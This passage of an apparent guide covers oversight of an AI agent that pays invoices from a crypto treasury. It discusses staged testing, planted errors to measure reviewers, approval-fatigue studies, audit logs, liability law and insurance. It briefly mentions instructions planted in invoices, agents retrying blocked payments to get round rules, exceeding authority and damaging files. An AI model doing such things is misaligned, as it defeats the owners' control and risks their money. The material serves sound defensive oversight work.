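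### Approval by vote or by absence of a veto

Some of these arrangements require people to approve an action, while others let it proceed unless someone blocks it. The proposal *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* would move Aave's manual steward from the first kind to the second. A risk company would submit a change, which would take effect after a day unless LlamaRisk or Aave's guardians cancelled it.

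| Arrangement | Who can prevent the change | If nobody responds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave's full vote | Token holders, by voting no or staying away | Nothing changes | In use |
| Aave's manual Risk Steward | Either of two signers | Nothing changes | In use |
| Aave's manual Risk Agents | LlamaRisk or the guardians, within a day | The change takes effect | Proposed |
| ENS endowment transactions | The Security Council, within nine days | The transaction can go ahead | In use |
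| Buterin's AI voters | The user, on issues the model flags | Depends on the design | Proposed |

Low turnout has opposite effects under the two kinds of rule, as the ENS vote in August shows. ENS DAO (2026) recorded 1.27 million tokens in favour, 480,690 against and about 56,500 abstentions. Votes in favour and abstentions totalled 1.33 million, above the quorum of 1 million. If each count had been a quarter lower, that total would have been just under 1 million and the proposal would have failed.

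Now suppose that the proposal had passed automatically unless 1 million tokens opposed it. The opponents had less than half that number, so it would have passed even if nobody had voted for it. Lower turnout would only have made a veto harder. In general, token holders can veto a proposal only if

turnout × share of voters opposed ≥ veto threshold

with turnout and the threshold both measured as shares of all tokens. If 5% of tokens vote and a veto takes 10%, token holders cannot stop anything, even unanimously.

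Lowering the threshold to 400,000 tokens would have let the opponents in August block the change, but it would also let any single holder with that many tokens block one. A critic in the ENS thread wrote that the company ENS Labs holds almost 4 million. The Foundation also received 1 million tokens for staff pay, equal to the quorum. It has promised not to vote with tokens it has yet to grant, but a thief who took over its account presumably could.

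The case for skipping a vote is strongest for routine proposals. In March 2026, an update to KPK's permissions received 1.22 million votes in favour and 0.09 of a token against, according to ENS DAO's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026). A vote on such a change may add little beyond delay if somebody competent has already checked it, but a near-unanimous result does not prove that anyone has.

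Giving the veto to a few named people avoids the turnout problem, because they can act without gathering thousands of votes. This works if they have enough time, understand the changes and are independent of whoever proposes them. It suits small changes within limits that voters have already approved, such as a modest increase in a borrowing cap. Changes of ownership, and changes to the limits themselves, should need a vote in favour. The Security Council's power to cancel the ENS Foundation's transactions expires in August 2028 unless ENS renews it. If the power lapses, the nine-day wait would still give people time to object, but the council could no longer stop a transaction.

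## Testing the checkpoints and the people who staff them

The treasury's design depends on several unmeasured numbers. For example, it assumes that the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and that a reviewer catches 70% of bad transactions. The organisation can test both assumptions before much money depends on them, in stages, starting where a mistake costs nothing.

### Four stages of deployment

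In the first stage, the agent runs on a copy of the blockchain. According to Alqithami, the developer platform Tenderly can make the copy from a chosen block and return a full trace of each transaction. The treasury could give its last 300 invoices to the agent and compare each resulting transaction with the payment the treasurer made.

The organisation should also use the copy to try to get past its own limits. A tester with the agent's key should try to pay a stranger, grant an unlimited allowance and raise the spending cap. Every attempt should fail. The tester can also change the ether price that the lending contract reads. If it drops 25%, the bot should repay $15,000, even if the director has paused invoice payments. The copy has no rival traders or liquidators, so it cannot show how they would react to a large swap.

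In the second stage, the agent drafts real payments but cannot sign them. The treasurer prepares each payment from the invoice before opening the agent's draft, because seeing the draft first could make its mistakes harder to notice. In the third stage, the agent pays approved suppliers from a wallet that holds only $1,000. After that, it gets the $3,000 wallet and the $1,000 daily cap.

The owner should decide before the first stage what evidence will justify each step, because almost any record can look good enough after two months without incident.

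| Stage | What the agent can do | Evidence needed to move on | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the blockchain | Anything its limits allow, with worthless tokens | Right recipient and amount on 300 past invoices; every forbidden action fails | Nothing |
| Proposals only | Draft real payments | 30 drafts in a row match the treasurer's own | Nothing, unless a person signs a bad draft |
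| Small funds | Pay approved suppliers up to $600 a day | 30 correct payments, and a rehearsal in which the director stops the agent within an hour | $1,000 |
| Normal limits | Pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 a day | Regular checks continue | $3,000 |

*Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) describes a manufacturing system that follows a similar path, from a read-only pilot to full automation. The treasury does not have to fully automate every task, and payments to new suppliers can stay at the proposal stage permanently.

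### What a clean record proves

If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n transactions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 transactions without an error, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The last column of the table applies the earlier cost rule to this upper limit, assuming that the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes and each request costs $4.

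| Record | Highest plausible error rate | Ask when the possible loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 transactions, no errors | 9.5% | about $60 |
| 100 transactions, no errors | 3.0% | about $190 |
| 300 transactions, no errors | 1.0% | about $575 |
| 300 transactions, one error | 1.6% | about $360 |
| 600 transactions, no errors | 0.5% | about $1,150 |

The true error rate is probably below the ceiling, so these thresholds are cautious. But an owner who wants evidence for the routine threshold of about $1,140 needs about 600 clean transactions. At three invoices a week, that would take about four years, so replaying old invoices is the only practical way to collect that many.

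The formula holds only if the transactions are a random sample of the work to come and the checker catches every error. If two suppliers sent 200 of the 300 invoices, the result is weak evidence about an invoice in an unfamiliar format. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 invoices puts the ceiling on the error rate at 1.4% rather than 1%.

An agent with a clean record can still be exploited, because attackers can keep trying until something works. Most contest sessions in the APort Vault experiment produced no forbidden payment, so a test with a few casual attackers could easily find nothing. Thieves also have little reason to attack a $1,000 wallet and may wait until the limits rise. The owner should therefore base the agent's maximum loss on what the organisation can afford, and use the clean record only to decide how often the agent must ask a person for approval.

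### How carefully people read requests

Human reviewers need testing as much as the agents do. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that must be validated, because heavy workloads, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

Reviewers fail in two main ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Sending reviewers fewer requests should help with fatigue but may do nothing about bias, because a biased reviewer may read every line of a request and still trust the output too much.

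The same report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A wallet that lets the director approve with one tap but requires a written reason for refusing could have the same effect.

Most of the recent experiments concern coding agents, but one studied wallets. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested experienced wallet users with six simulated signing requests, two of them dangerous. One group saw a screen like MetaMask's, and the other saw the same screen with a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label added. On the ordinary screen, 36.5% of people signed an unlimited token allowance and 32.7% signed a phishing request. In the group that saw the explanations and labels, the figures were 9.8% and 17.7%.

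The explanations also made people less likely to sign a medium-risk token swap, which 73% signed without them and 51% signed with them. No real money was at stake. The paper reports 64 people in each group, but its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

The most worrying result comes from a study of coding agents reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). While 1,053 paid testers used the company's agent, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and people may be more careful with their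 own money.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed all the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the fault, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others.

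Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday assistants that could spend money, send messages and read private data. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first wrote standing rules for each kind of action, then handled the cases those rules left for them to decide. A third group decided only the cases that a model escalated to them.

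The table compares how often people stopped the bad actions they faced.

| Study | Task | How common bad actions were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Duan | Wallet requests with explanations | 2 in 6 | 86% |
| Qin and Duan | Wallet requests on an ordinary screen | 2 in 6 | 65% |
| Yan | Everyday actions, all reviewed | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden faults | 2 in 6 tasks | 39% |
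| Yan | Everyday actions referred back by the user's own rules | 7 in 18 before the rules applied | 33% |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands | 1 per session | 14% |

Finding a fault in code is harder than refusing a payment, so the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. But the assumed catch rate of 70% is clearly not a safe default. A rate of 13.6% would raise the routine threshold from $1,140 to about $5,900. Bad requests were rare in Anthropic's test, as they are in the treasury's work, but the director sees a few requests a week rather than dozens in a sitting.

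Asking reviewers how careful they are is not enough to establish how well they review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, found that 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and a third said they had become less careful over time. Better displays can also increase reviewers' confidence without improving their judgement. The interface built for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

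Poor review also contributes to damage in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The treasury can test how well its reviewer catches mistakes by planting some. Suppose the treasurer mixes 20 false requests with the genuine ones, and the director catches 14. The estimate of d, the share of mistakes she catches, is then 0.7, but with so few tests the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.86. The routine threshold could therefore be from about $930 to $1,670. Catching 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 0.60–0.78, but a small organisation would need years to run that many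 tests.

The planted errors should resemble both accidents and attacks. They could include:

- a wrong amount
- an invoice the organisation has already paid
- a known supplier's name with a different address
- a token allowance larger than the payment
- a new owner for the account

The results for each kind of error matter more than the total. A director who catches all ten wrong amounts but only four of ten altered addresses scores 14 out of 20, but thieves are more likely to alter the address than the amount.

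Frequent tests make a reviewer look better than she is. If the treasurer plants 20 errors in a year with 150 genuine invoices, almost one request in eight is false, compared with the agent's assumed error rate of one in 200, so the director will learn to expect mistakes. Planting one error a month gives a more realistic result, but it takes 20 months to plant all 20. A practical compromise is to run one concentrated test, treat its score as optimistic, and then test monthly.

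The tests must not put money at risk. Signatures on a Safe transaction do not expire, so a planted payment to a stranger could become a real loss. The treasurer should use recipient addresses that the organisation secretly controls, and test changes to owners and allowances on a separate account with no money in it. The director should know that tests take place, but not when. The treasurer should count the genuine payments the director refuses, because the director could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

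Showing reviewers their results may help them catch more faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect of seeing a single failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that regular tests would work better than an annual exercise.

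If two people have to sign, both should face the same 20 planted errors. Suppose each misses six. If their mistakes are independent, about two errors will get past both. If five get past both, the second signature adds very little.

### Remedies and their risks

Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but they may not stop people from approving excessive actions. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own rules received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action. The rule writers may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything harmful, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

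Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a person. The treasury should instead cut approval requests by having the policy engine settle more cases outright.

Grouping payments would let the director review a week's invoices in one sitting. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people may think harder about a whole piece of work. But they may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they caught an error. A batch can hide one bad payment among several good ones, so the director should be able to refuse each payment separately.

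Automated first review did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. The company's classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic built the classifier for coding, so it would need separate tests on payments. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in tests with the safety company Apollo Research.

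AWS recommends an automated first review so that people see only the ambiguous cases. Those cases are harder to decide, and reviewers may trust a request more because software has already passed it. The errors planted to test reviewers should therefore include some that have passed the automated check.

An automated reviewer also needs a sensible response to repeated blocks. If Anthropic's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the product goes back to asking the user. This sends the most suspicious sessions to a human, the weaker reviewer in Anthropic's own test. An agent that handles payments should instead stop until someone has investigated.

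Some automated reviewers predict what the user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues built one from the data-sharing choices of 205 people in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall, and its high-confidence predictions 94.4% of the time. The method is risky for payments, because a system trained on a tired reviewer's decisions will learn to approve. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

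Rotation has the least evidence, and none of these experiments tested it. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, which supports short shifts for people who review dozens of requests a day. The treasury's director handles so few requests that tiredness is unlikely to be the main problem. A replacement would know less about the suppliers, and each additional signer is another person a thief can try to deceive.

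### Measures worth keeping

The treasury can track its checkpoints with six measures.

| Measure | What it is for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions escalated | Judging how much work the rules create for the reviewer | A rise with no new suppliers to explain it |
| Share of requests refused | Finding cases that the policy engine could reject itself | Repeated refusals of the same kind |
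| Response time | Setting delays and expiry times | Answers that come too late, or approvals within seconds |
| Planted errors caught | Estimating d | A missed change of address or owner |
| Losses within limits | Finding harm that no rule prevented | Any loss, however small |
| Time to revoke | Estimating how much a compromised agent could take | More than an hour in a rehearsal |

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Ou mentions one framework that aims to escalate 10% to 15% of decisions, but a fixed target makes little sense for a treasury because the right share depends on how many invoices are large, unusual or from new suppliers.

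A high approval rate is consistent with both excellent and worthless review, and only planted errors can distinguish them. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests, but even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of payments if only one in 200 were wrong.

Losses within limits are losses from transactions that every rule allowed. If the agent pays a regular supplier's $600 bill twice in one week, the recipient and the daily totals may both look normal. Even if the organisation gets the money back, it should record the error and add a check for repeated invoice numbers.

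The director and the treasurer rehearse an emergency stop to measure the time to revoke. The clock starts with an alert and stops only when a test transaction signed with the agent's key fails. If they took a whole weekend to stop the agent, the delay could cost $3,000 under the rolling cap.

### What the decision log must hold

The organisation needs its own log because a blockchain records the transactions that went ahead but not the proposals that the policy engine refused, the invoice behind a payment or what the director saw before she signed.

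For part of this job, Alqithami proposes a Policy Decision Record, a signed statement that a policy engine approved or rejected a specific intended action before anyone signed the transaction. The record uses the JSON Web Token format, a common way of packaging signed data, so different wallets and services could check it. It covers only the engine's decision, so the log needs a separate entry for the human decision.

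*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example of such an entry. The entry identifies the agent, the policy and its version, the time, and the person who approved the action. It also contains a hash of the material concerned, a link to the previous record and several signatures.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions that an auditor should be able to answer from a log. The treasury could answer them as follows for the new supplier's bill of 5,000 USDT.

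| Question | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The full transaction, its hash and its eventual result |
| In what context? | Invoice 118, the simulation and its block number, and any earlier attempts |
| Did it follow the rules? | The policy version, the result of each rule, and the fact that the recipient was new |
| Who was responsible? | The agent and model version, the director's identity, her decision and her reason |
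| Is the record trustworthy? | Signatures and a hash of the previous entry |

Nian and colleagues prove that leaving one necessary field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Suppose a rule requires the director to approve every payment to a new recipient. If the log omits whether the recipient was new at the time, an auditor with only the log cannot tell whether a payment without her approval broke the rule.

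Auditors also need to see earlier attempts. The policy engine might block a payment, and the agent might then change the details, try again and get the director's approval. An auditor who sees only the approved attempt cannot tell whether the agent was correcting an honest mistake or trying to get around the rules.

The log should also record the exact version of the software that made each decision. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that coordinate medical care, includes this so that an auditor can reconstruct a decision with the same evaluator rather than a later build. The treasury's log should therefore record the versions of the policy engine and the display as well as the model.

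Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from none at all to signed records that outsiders can verify. The grades in between cover logs that only accept additions, and logs in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes, but someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash. The treasury can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its accountant each week. In the paper's tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

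### When to lower the limits again

Evidence from testing applies to the setup that produced it. The organisation should therefore lower the agent's limits, or return to an earlier stage, when:

- the model, its instructions or its tools change
- the agent pays the wrong person or amount, even if the money comes back
- the reviewer's score on planted errors falls sharply
- a new person takes over as reviewer, or the approval display changes
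- an emergency rehearsal takes longer than the agreed time
- the agent begins a new kind of work

How far the organisation should go back depends on which evidence no longer applies. A new reviewer needs a fresh set of planted errors, but the agent does not have to replay 300 invoices. If one error turns up in 300 transactions, the earlier table supports lowering the threshold from about $575 to $360. If an instruction planted in an invoice caused the error, the organisation should suspend payments instead, because the attacker can repeat the attack.

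A change of model invalidates the agent's clean record, and even a small update can matter. Test results can go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic compared its coding agent with OpenAI's using the versions available on 17 July 2026. When it published the comparison on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before that could change the results.

The treasury should therefore repeat the test on the copy of the blockchain whenever the model changes. The 300 old invoices took two years to collect, but software can replay them in far less time. The replay covers only the kinds of invoice the organisation has already seen, so the new model should also complete the proposal and small-funds stages before it gets the $3,000 wallet.

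## Deciding who answers for the agent's transactions

Suppose a $3,000 invoice arrives from one approved supplier and the agent pays another, which has gone out of business. The organisation's chance of recovering the loss from anyone else depends partly on how the mistake got through. The payment may have exceeded the agent's cap and needed approval from the director, who gave it. The organisation may have raised the invoice wallet's daily cap to $3,000, so the agent paid without her approval. Or the cap may still have been $1,000, but a fault in the signing service's software let the payment through.

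| | Director approved it | Within the preset limits | Provider's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it valid on the blockchain? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the organisation authorise it? | Yes, unless the display misled her | Arguable | No |
| Who probably bears the loss? | The organisation | The organisation, unless its contract with the agent's provider says otherwise | The organisation, unless it wins a claim against the provider |

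A transaction is valid if it carries the right signature and satisfies the account's own rules. The network accepted all three payments because the $1,000 cap existed only in the signing service. If a smart account had enforced the cap, the faulty payment would have failed.

Whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the organisation consented to it. This is hard to decide when the organisation allowed payments of up to $3,000 to approved suppliers but never wanted to pay one of them for someone else's work. Even if the answer is clear, who bears the loss still depends on the law and on contracts.

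### Payment authorisation in US law

AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). They cannot own property or owe damages, so responsibility for an agent's mistakes has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other person or company.

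The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying it directly to AI agents, because software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. They would instead use agency law to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and prevent them through software controls. They also mention that Air Canada was held responsible for wrong information its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger.

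Payment law is more specific. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, disputes between customers and their banks are largely settled. A customer who gives credentials to someone else, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow, unless the customer had told the bank that the permission was withdrawn or the bank broke its own security procedures. The details depend on the type of payment:

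- For electronic transfers from a consumer's account, Regulation E presumes that the consumer authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.
- For consumer credit cards, Regulation Z asks whether whoever made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. The cardholder can also dispute a purchase that did not arrive as agreed.
- For business payment orders and all wire transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

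If the treasury had sent the $3,000 through a bank, it would therefore have had little chance of recovering it from the bank in the first two versions. It would have had a stronger case in the third if the cap was part of the agreed security procedure.

The law is far less settled on disputes between a user and the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case under the common law, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking meets every condition the traveller set, but the traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. In the treasury's second version, the organisation could similarly argue that its instruction to pay an invoice meant paying the company that sent it. The provider would point to the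 limits.

Better drafting would leave less to dispute. Goodwin advises providers to define the permitted transactions, amounts and recipients, and to state how much discretion the agent has when the instructions are silent. It also advises them to keep a record of what the user reviewed and authorised, since a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. If the treasury specified that a listed supplier could be paid only against its own invoice, it would have a much stronger claim that the mistaken payment was unauthorised, even though the wallet's limits allowed it.

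### Why nobody can reverse the payment

When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the card issuer investigates and may return the money. In practice, the merchant bears the loss. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, keeps this protection and also requires a person to approve every purchase.

A DeFi payment usually has no such company in the middle. Validators check that a transaction is properly signed but don't check the invoice behind it. An exchange or lending contract runs on code, with no staff to hear a complaint, and the DAO that governs it normally has no power over tokens already in someone else's wallet. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens, but it has little reason to judge a dispute over an invoice, and freezing them does not repay the sender.

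That leaves the recipient and the companies the organisation has contracts with. Those contracts often limit what it can recover. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, an organisation that paid $50 a month for its model could recover at most $600 of the $3,000 from the provider.

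MetaMask's terms, in an extract published by ConductAtlas, also cap liability at the fees the customer paid for the service at fault in the last twelve months, but raise the cap to $25,000 if the customer has paid no fees. On a literal reading, a customer who had paid $99 could recover at most $99, while one who had paid nothing could claim the whole $3,000. Either customer would still have to prove the company liable.

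### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act does not require human oversight of the treasury's agent, which pays the organisation's invoices and manages its loan. The Act's oversight requirement, in Article 14, applies to systems it classifies as high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended use is listed in the Act's *Annex III*. The list includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not making payments, trading or operating a wallet.

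The duty does not apply yet, even to the systems on the list. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

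A wallet agent could fall within the Act if a company sold it to decide which individuals should receive loans, because it would then be judging creditworthiness. The position is less clear for an agent sold as able to handle any financial task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if high-risk uses are foreseeable and the provider does not consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promoted those uses. A business that changes the purpose of someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding.

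### Signed mandates as evidence

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop. The protocol creates signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may place a particular order, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to create them. If a person is present:

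1. The merchant signs the final order.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model, shows the order to the user.
3. The user signs "closed" mandates, which a hash ties to that exact order.

If the person will be absent, they first sign "open" mandates that set constraints on the order and payment. These include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then chooses an order and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that the order and payment meet the constraints.

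For the mistaken invoice, a closed mandate signed by the director would be strong evidence that she saw the wrong supplier's name and agreed to pay it. If she had been absent, the result would depend on the constraints she had set. "Pay any approved supplier up to $3,000" would allow the mistake, while a constraint naming the supplier that sent the invoice would block it. Mandates would help the organisation most in the third version, where an open mandate with a $1,000 limit and a closed one for $3,000 would together show that somebody had failed to check the limit.

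Wagman points out that a mandate can't prove the agent understood its instructions. She wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent should ask the user first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That would help with foreseeable choices, but no list of conditions can cover every mistake.

AP2 also has a gap when the person is absent. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second order unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the first. The agent is responsible for following this rule, even though AP2 treats it as a potential attacker, so merchants and payment companies would need their own way to detect reuse.

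AP2 leaves dispute resolution and the rules for keeping evidence to others. Support for digital currencies is still on AP2's roadmap, so for now the treasury has to rely on its decision log and transaction signatures.

### Escrow and underwriting

Evidence is little use to a user if nobody has agreed to compensate them. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money while an agent works and compensating the user if it fails. For a task such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee, which an escrow account holds until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreement.

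Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. The standard therefore adds an underwriter, who charges a premium and promises compensation for specified failures. The agent's provider may also have to deposit collateral, which it can lose if the agent fails.

In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral. At the same rates, covering the treasury's $3,000 payment would cost $60, with $300 of collateral. If the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and a mistake loses the whole amount, the expected loss is only $15. The cover would be worth buying if the error rate were above 2%, or if the organisation could not survive the loss. The standard does not set prices, and an underwriter would find the error rate as hard to estimate as the owner does.

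Under this standard, if the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, a person must sign to accept the full risk before the task can continue. If the task is covered, the user's assistant agent and the underwriter can release the money without human approval. An owner should therefore check whether pressing "approve" means agreeing to a payment or giving up compensation.

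### Promises backed by a deposit

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues propose verifiable agent insurance, in which the agent's provider backs specific promises with its own money, such as a promise that the agent will never pay more than $1,000 at once. The provider records the promise in a smart contract and deposits funds to pay claims. As the agent works, software logs its actions and sends the user signed hashes of the log, so the provider can't alter the log later without detection.

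A user who finds a broken promise files a claim and deposits a bond. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a violation, or is missing or altered, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and important actions in a structured form, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. At that rate, the bond has to be large enough to discourage people from challenging good transactions in the hope of an error. For a $3,000 payout, a random challenge stops being profitable at a bond of about $240, because

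0.074 × $3,000 ≈ 0.926 × $240

A $1,000 promise would cover the third version of the mistaken payment. A promise to pay only approved suppliers would not cover the second, since the wrong supplier was on the approved list. The verifier can check a rule against a log, but not whether the agent's choice was sensible.

Both schemes assume that someone other than the organisation provides the agent. If the organisation runs its own agent, a deposit it makes would only compensate it with its own money, so it would need an outside underwriter.

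### What one wallet's loss cover excludes

MetaMask's Transaction Shield subscription provides cover of up to $10,000 a month and costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year, according to MetaMask's *How to protect your transactions with Transaction Shield*. It covers up to 100 transactions a month. Consensys, the company behind the wallet, sets out the conditions in its *MetaMask Transaction Shield Limited Supplemental Terms of Use* (2025). The cover applies if MetaMask showed the user that a transaction was covered and gave no warning of the risk, and the user then lost assets. The user has 21 days from the transaction to claim.

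The terms exclude "purely economic loss", including cases where the transaction and the wallet worked as expected. That probably rules out the first two versions of the treasury's mistake, since the wallet sent the right amount to the address it received. The cover also excludes:

- losses after the user ignored a warning that the transaction would not be covered
- thefts that exploit a flaw in a protocol or smart contract
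- later losses from a token allowance granted before the subscription began
- transactions that MetaMask did not sign exclusively, which could exclude a multisig with other signers

Even in the third version, a payout is doubtful, because the subscription covers failures of the scanner that looks for risky transactions, and a broken spending cap is a different fault. Consensys states that the product is not insurance and does not cover a cyberattack on MetaMask's own systems. A subscriber also accepts the payout as the only remedy for a covered loss. The treasury might still benefit from the subscription when the scanner misses a scam, but it should not expect compensation for a misdirected invoice.

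### Whether approval shifts the blame

Chandler Fang, a co-author of the Agentic Risk Standard, says the financial system currently has no option but to defer all liability to a human (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). An approval button is an easy way for a provider to do this. If the customer presses it, the provider can say that the customer authorised the loss, even if the screen showed only hexadecimal characters or the request was the fiftieth that day. The button may also stop few bad actions, as Anthropic's test of its coding agent showed.

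Whether the director deserves blame depends on what she could have found out. If her screen showed the wrong supplier's name and she could open the invoice, she could have compared the two in a minute. If an attacker had altered her screen to show the right supplier, much as attackers altered what Bybit's signers saw, her approval would be little evidence of how careful she was.

The usual reply is that people take more care when they know they will answer for the result. Wagman suggests assigning each loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. She cites the card industry, which gave businesses a strong reason to adopt chip technology by making those that hadn't bear certain fraud losses. The argument is good, but it supports holding providers responsible more than reviewers, because a company can fix a misleading screen for all its customers at once, while a tired reviewer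 can't make themselves more attentive.

Making the director pay personally could also lead her to refuse too many payments. Suppose a bad payment costs the organisation $3,000 and wrongly refusing a good one costs it $50. Refusing a payment benefits the organisation only if the chance that it is bad exceeds 50 ÷ 3,050, or about 1.6%. A director who had to repay the $3,000 but not the $50 would want to refuse any payment she had the slightest doubt about.

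The organisation should therefore bear the financial loss from honest mistakes and make the director responsible for specific checks, such as comparing each request with the invoice and phoning new suppliers. The contract with the provider should make the provider responsible for displaying transactions accurately and enforcing the limits, and should cap its liability at no less than the amount the agent can spend. If the director can't tell what a request will do, she should be free to refuse it without proving that anything is wrong.
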